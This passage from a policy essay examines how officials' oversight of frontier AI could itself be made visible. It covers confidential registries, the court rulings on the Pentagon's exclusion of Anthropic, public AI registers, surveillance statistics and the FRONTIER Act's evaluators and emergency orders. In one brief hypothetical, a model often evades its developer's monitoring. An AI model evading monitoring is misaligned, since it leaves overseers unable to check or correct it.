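Much of what developers send to California's officials is confidential too, and so is everything in Hadfield's proposed registry. Critics can fairly object that the phrase "visible oversight" is misleading, because only the state can see what companies report to such a registry.

Tax law suggests an answer, because officials keep each person's return secret but anyone can read the rates, the exemptions and the courts' judgments in tax disputes. A taxpayer who thinks an inspector has singled her out can compare her case with the rules and with earlier cases. In the same way, an AI registry could keep its entries secret, including models' test results, while officials published the threshold, every suspension and the reasons for it. Hadfield's registry could meet this standard if legislators required officials to publish their decisions, but the June order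 fails it because its rules are secret.

The answer works less well when officials do nothing. Suppose a developer submits a confidential summary warning that its newest model often evades the company's monitoring, and the official who reads it files it away. She has made no decision that anyone else can see. Even if the summary leaked, a lawsuit over her inaction would probably fail. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, a purpose for which it had not approved them. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

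Contestation therefore tends to protect companies from excessive oversight more than it protects the public from weak oversight. This problem predates the June order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards body access to their new models but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

### Who can bring a challenge

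American courts normally hear a challenge to a decision only from someone it has concretely harmed. A developer that officials have fined or shut down easily meets this requirement, but a person who fears that officials have let a dangerous model through usually doesn't. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and Illinois's law gives private citizens no right to sue.

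Outsiders can still take part in a case that a company has brought. When Anthropic challenged its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, those who filed arguments supporting it included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. But they could do so only because Anthropic had sued. Anthropic did not go to court over the Fable order, though one of its customers challenged the order. In June, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and there was no public order for a judge to review.

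Companies may prefer a quiet agreement to a lawsuit. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the White House in a pact on independent audits and internal controls. Audits may well improve safety, but if a company breaks a promise that is only morally binding, a member of the public can't ask a judge to enforce it. Smaller developers have a different complaint about such agreements, since they are often absent when officials negotiate with the largest laboratories but have to live with the results.

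Congress is the closest thing everyone else has to a channel for contesting the framework, and its usefulness depends on who controls it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it assessed models and to question the basis for the controls on Anthropic. As members of the minority, they could not compel an answer. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale predicts that the new majorities will use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine the executive branch's handling of AI. Joshua Geltzer, who co-wrote the alert, also worked on Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and the firm sells advice on such inquiries, so it has an interest in predicting many of them. The forecast is still plausible, but the same secret framework would have faced much less scrutiny if Democrats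 had lost.

### Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Judges are most reluctant to overrule officials on national security, which is what officials will cite when they restrict a powerful model. Two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic point in opposite directions and suggest how much this reluctance matters.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26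 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. The case about the first law, which Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* describes as aimed at adversaries who sabotage or subvert defence systems, went to Judge Rita Lin in California. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

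Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, but the D.C. Circuit refused a similar request for temporary relief in April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply in wartime.

The final rulings followed the same pattern. In August, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California (2026) accepted that the government deserves deference on weighty questions of national security. But she found that most of the Pentagon's concerns applied equally to any AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The only concern specific to Anthropic was "trust", and officials had said they could not trust the company because of its hostility in the press and its criticism of their views on AI. She concluded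 from officials' words and actions at the time that they were punishing the company for that criticism. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she called the government's actions "illegal and baseless".

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

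The judges disagreed about the significance of Claude's opacity. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented in Washington, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and considered the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin reasoned that opacity could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out one supplier, since its rivals' models are opaque too.

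The majority explains well why the Pentagon might stop buying from Anthropic. No army wants software that may refuse an order. Its explanation of why the 2018 act applies is less convincing. The act defines a supply-chain risk as a risk that somebody may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. An ordinary customer who disliked those terms would buy from someone else. The Pentagon's best answer is that it also had to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, which it could not do just by ending its own purchases.

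*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes to reconcile two Supreme Court precedents that give judges conflicting guidance. In 2018 the court upheld President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, deferring to the security reasons he gave despite his remarks about Muslims. In 2019 it rejected his administration's stated reason for asking about citizenship in the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. If deference follows expertise, a judge should listen closely to the Pentagon on whether a model might fail in combat, but need not accept the Pentagon's stated reasons for acting. Thayer (2026), who had also submitted arguments for the government in Washington, accepts part of this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer thinks Judge Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the military's needs, but agrees that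 national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Anthropic's means of contesting its exclusion matter as much to the argument about registries as whether it won. Under the 2018 act, Hegseth had to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also had to give the company notice and a chance to respond, though in urgent cases these may come after the decision. The company then had 60 days to go to court. These duties come close to meeting Pettit's conditions, and they gave Anthropic a written decision to challenge. OpenAI had no comparable protections when officials asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. If a registry law required written findings and prompt review before officials could suspend a model, a developer would be better placed than OpenAI was, even if its case went to judges who usually side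 with the government.

But the review has to be quick. The D.C. Circuit had promised to hurry, yet it did not rule until 25 September. Even if Anthropic had won, the ruling would have come three weeks after the Pentagon's 2 September deadline for removing the company's products, including Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as still pending in mid-November.

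## Making the state's own actions visible

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's decision because the law required Hegseth to put it in writing. A registry does not by itself require officials to put their decisions in writing. If only officials can read the entries, they can monitor companies without outside scrutiny. Some governments have tried to make their own conduct visible by listing the AI systems they use or publishing figures on their use of secret powers. A bill in Congress would give independent evaluators a role in federal oversight.

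### Registers of the government's own AI

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of municipal AI in September 2020. Amsterdam's first few entries included a system for checking parked cars and a model that helped inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate first. Several of Helsinki's were chatbots. Entries described the system's data, how it worked, the risk of discrimination and how staff supervised it.

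The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied how welfare offices use automated systems, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that such registers make AI look like an ordinary municipal service by presenting it apart from its politics. They called the result "ethics theater". A resident can read a careful account of a parking chatbot without learning how the state chooses whom to investigate for fraud, and the register doesn't prompt her to ask whether the city should use a system at all.

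The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal only partly supports the case for public AI registries. The national tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, and its risk model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input. An honest registry entry listing the model's inputs could have exposed the use of citizenship years earlier. But much of the damage came from harsh repayment rules and from officials who ignored parents' objections, which an entry about the model would not have revealed.

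National governments have since built larger registers:

| Register | Entries | What may stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, from December 2022 | 109 at launch; about 1,000 in 2025 | Systems whose publication would harm police, defence or intelligence work |
| UK transparency records, compulsory for ministries from February 2024 | 33 in January 2025 | Security and intelligence agencies; details exempt from freedom-of-information law |
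| US federal inventories, under a 2020 executive order | 2,133 for 2024 | Intelligence agencies; individual Pentagon systems |

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024), in *Focus on AI in Central Government*, counted 433 AI systems and found only about 5 per cent of them in the national register. This figure exaggerates the failure, because some of the unregistered systems were experiments and the government had given priority to high-risk systems. But agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, so they could hardly have known which of those were high-risk.

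The Guardian's *UK government failing to list use of AI on mandatory register* (2024) reported that no ministry had added an entry nine months after registration became compulsory. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later criticised the slow progress. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain an internal assessment of a model for detecting benefit fraud. The assessment showed that the model selected some groups of claimants disproportionately. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (2023) checked the inventories of 20 agencies and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate.

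Even a complete list would describe systems without recording what they did to people. Amsterdam spent years on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and worked hard to remove its bias. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model was biased again, against different groups, and the city abandoned it. Outsiders could judge what happened because Amsterdam gave journalists access to the model and its results, which told them much more than a register entry would.

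These lists of government systems could reveal conflicts of interest in AI oversight if they named suppliers, because an agency that restricts one developer's model may be a customer of its rival. But the exemptions cover the most likely cases. The NSA, which sets the threshold for the federal preview scheme, doesn't have to list its own systems, and the EU's database keeps police and border systems in a section closed to the public.

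### What the surveillance figures counted

US surveillance law is a longer-running test of publishing figures about secret powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI ask a secret court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this could cover the records of nearly all domestic phone calls, on the theory that the NSA needed the whole collection to find a suspect's unknown contacts. Although the statute was public, few people knew how the government interpreted it. Senator Ron Wyden knew but was forbidden to explain, and in 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

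The Justice Department publicly reported to Congress that it had made 212 applications for business records in 2012, which sounds like a few hundred investigations. Then in June 2013 the Guardian published an order leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That one order required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over the records of all its customers' calls, every day for three months. The figure of 212 was accurate, but the public could learn almost nothing from it because it counted applications and not the people they affected.

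After the leak, officials declassified court opinions and began publishing an annual statistical report. The first, for 2013, showed that one order under another law, section 702, covered 89,138 foreign targets. An independent federal board with access to classified files reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the programme and required annual figures and a declassification review of the secret court's significant opinions.

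The new figures were more useful because they showed that orders on 40 targets had brought the NSA about 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting three years of these records because phone companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. It later stopped the collection. Technical problems seem to have been the main reason, but the published totals made the programme harder to defend.

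Other numbers stayed hidden. The count of section 702 targets left out Americans whose messages the NSA collected because they had written to a target, and the government has never produced a full estimate of how many there were. The law also exempted the FBI from reporting how often it searched this material for information about Americans. The first figure officials released, for 2021, was up to 3.4 million searches, more than half of them connected with a single investigation into foreign hacking.

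A total of that kind doesn't show which searches were sensible and which were abusive. The abuses became public through a court opinion that officials released in 2023. It described searches for people arrested at protests and one for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Reviewers had found these because the system recorded individual searches.

### Independent evaluators and the FRONTIER Act

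The independent evaluators that Leicht recommends would spread knowledge of AI beyond the executive. Two such organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

The bill he favours is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. It had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

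Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would file a public-facing registration much like New York's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the registrations and incident reports, and would have to make rules through public notice and comment. This alone would improve on the unpublished federal framework.

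The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator that the Under Secretary had licensed. The process would run as follows:

1. The evaluator gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
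3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The developer and officials receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before officials read it, and officials can't later deny having received the warning. State attorneys general may also ask to receive the reports and referrals, so someone outside the federal government could know if the Secretary ignored a referral.

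Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law, so evaluation methods can change as models do. OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and tells the Government Accountability Office to check this every year, but it has no similar test of their independence from the department that licenses them. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence on finding, for example, that new technology has made its methods obsolete, which is partly a matter of opinion. An evaluator that had embarrassed the department would therefore have reason to fear losing its licence. Letting evaluators appeal to a panel that the Under Secretary didn't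 appoint would help.

The public would also see less than the evaluators do. The evaluators' reports to the Under Secretary are exempt from FOIA, so outsiders would depend on the developer's redacted copy. In a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that exceptions for security and trade secrets can cover almost anything unless somebody rules on disputed redactions. The bill gives that job to the Under Secretary, but only federal and state officials, not journalists, may ask for a ruling.

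Khan also noted that no certified assessors exist yet, and suggested that the government might do the work faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors may be more independent of the companies, but using them would again concentrate knowledge in the executive. The lack of certified assessors matters because the bill also blocks state laws on the same subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the block would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for evaluators would take years to build. Until then, the public could lose some of the state disclosures without gaining the federal ones.

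### The bill's emergency orders

The bill's rules on emergency orders would do the most to make officials' actions visible. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it, first provisionally and then by a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on new findings. Each order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

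If this had been law in June 2026, and Fable 5 had used enough compute to be covered, the Commerce Department would have owed Anthropic a preliminary explanation and, on request, a hearing where the company could see the information behind the order. Officials would also have had to state their conditions at the start, which would have made it harder to get extra promises later.

But no court could have reviewed the evidence for a provisional order until a final order replaced it, although a company could still have brought a constitutional claim. A provisional order can last 45 days, so one could have covered all 18 days of the controls on Fable. The public would have had no right to see the order either, because the department is required to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind. If officials let a provisional order lapse, they would never have to publish anything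 about it.

The bill addresses the worry that a new law would simply add to the older powers by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model for that reason by any other means. An official could still avoid the rule, and would have a strong incentive to do so, by giving a different reason, such as doubts about a supplier's trustworthiness.

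The protection also does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a more efficient model below that threshold would be exempt from the bill's duties but would not benefit from its restriction on older powers. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but never lower it, so better training methods would leave more models outside both the duties and the protection.

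### Five rules for an AI registry

A legislature that wanted officials to be as legible as the companies could add these rules to a registry law:

1. The registry's software logs every search, viewing and copy of an entry, with the official's name and reason. An inspector outside the department can read the log, and nobody can edit it.
2. The department tells a company within 30 days that an official has consulted its entry or passed it on, unless a judge allows a delay.
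3. Twice a year the department publishes totals of searches, transfers to other agencies, orders, and informal requests to delay or restrict a model.
4. The department reports to committees of the legislature on its use of these powers, including its interpretation of the law and any warnings it chose not to act on.
5. The law expires after a fixed term unless the legislature renews it. On expiry, the department deletes the confidential entries but keeps the log.

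A log of who opens registry records would reveal if an aide looked up a company's unreleased models the morning after its chief executive criticised the minister. Estonia already lets citizens see which public bodies have looked at their data in many state databases. The FRONTIER Act would restrict confidential reports to staff with a specific need to know, but it doesn't require a record of who opened them. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time. Germer is writing about companies, but oversight of officials also needs such records, because officials can easily revise their reasons after a scandal.

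A log fails if nobody reads it, or if every official types "safety review" as the reason. It also fails if one person downloads the whole registry and colleagues work from the copy. At ICE, a single employee received some 47,000 responses from the IRS, and a log would have recorded little of what happened to them afterwards. The software should therefore count every entry in a download and require a named official to approve any transfer.

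Notice alerts someone with a motive to complain. A developer might learn that officials had passed its safety results to a procurement office, and could object before the next contract. American tax law has a narrow notice requirement, under which the government must tell a taxpayer when prosecutors charge an official with snooping in their return. Notice could tip off a company under investigation, so a judge should be able to delay it, though delays could then become routine. Notice also can't replace the inspector, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may keep quiet.

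Published totals would expose pressure that no single company wants to discuss. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because officials asked, and a count of formal orders would have missed that request. The third rule therefore covers requests, though officials could evade it by telephoning without keeping a record. Companies should also have to report such calls to the inspector, so that the two counts can be compared. The choice of unit matters as much as it did in 2012, because one order may remove a model from a laboratory's test server or from hundreds of millions of users. The totals should therefore give the number of customers affected.

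Reports to the legislature are the best protection against a secret interpretation of the statute. They would also expose inaction, but the reports required by the FRONTIER Act would mostly miss it. The twice-yearly report must cover emergency orders and challenges to them, but the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to tell Congress about an evaluator's warning that led to no order. A separate annual report, with names removed, would describe incidents at the companies but not the government's response.

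As Wyden's experience shows, a report can fail because committee members who learn something from a classified document may be unable to tell voters or even other legislators. In 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't give the rest of the House a briefing paper on the telephone programme that the administration had prepared for members to read before they voted. Legal interpretations should therefore be public by default, with only the facts of a particular case removed. A hostile or indifferent majority can still ignore what it reads, so the minority needs the reports too.

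An expiry date would require officials to ask Congress to renew a power, which would expose any power they keep without being able to say what they have used it for. Section 215 had an expiry date from the beginning. It had no effect before 2013, when most members of Congress knew little about the telephone programme and repeatedly renewed the section. By the next deadline, in 2015, the programme was widely known, and its supporters could not pass a simple renewal. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. If Congress adds one, it should fall some months after a full report is due, and the block on state laws should expire on the same day.
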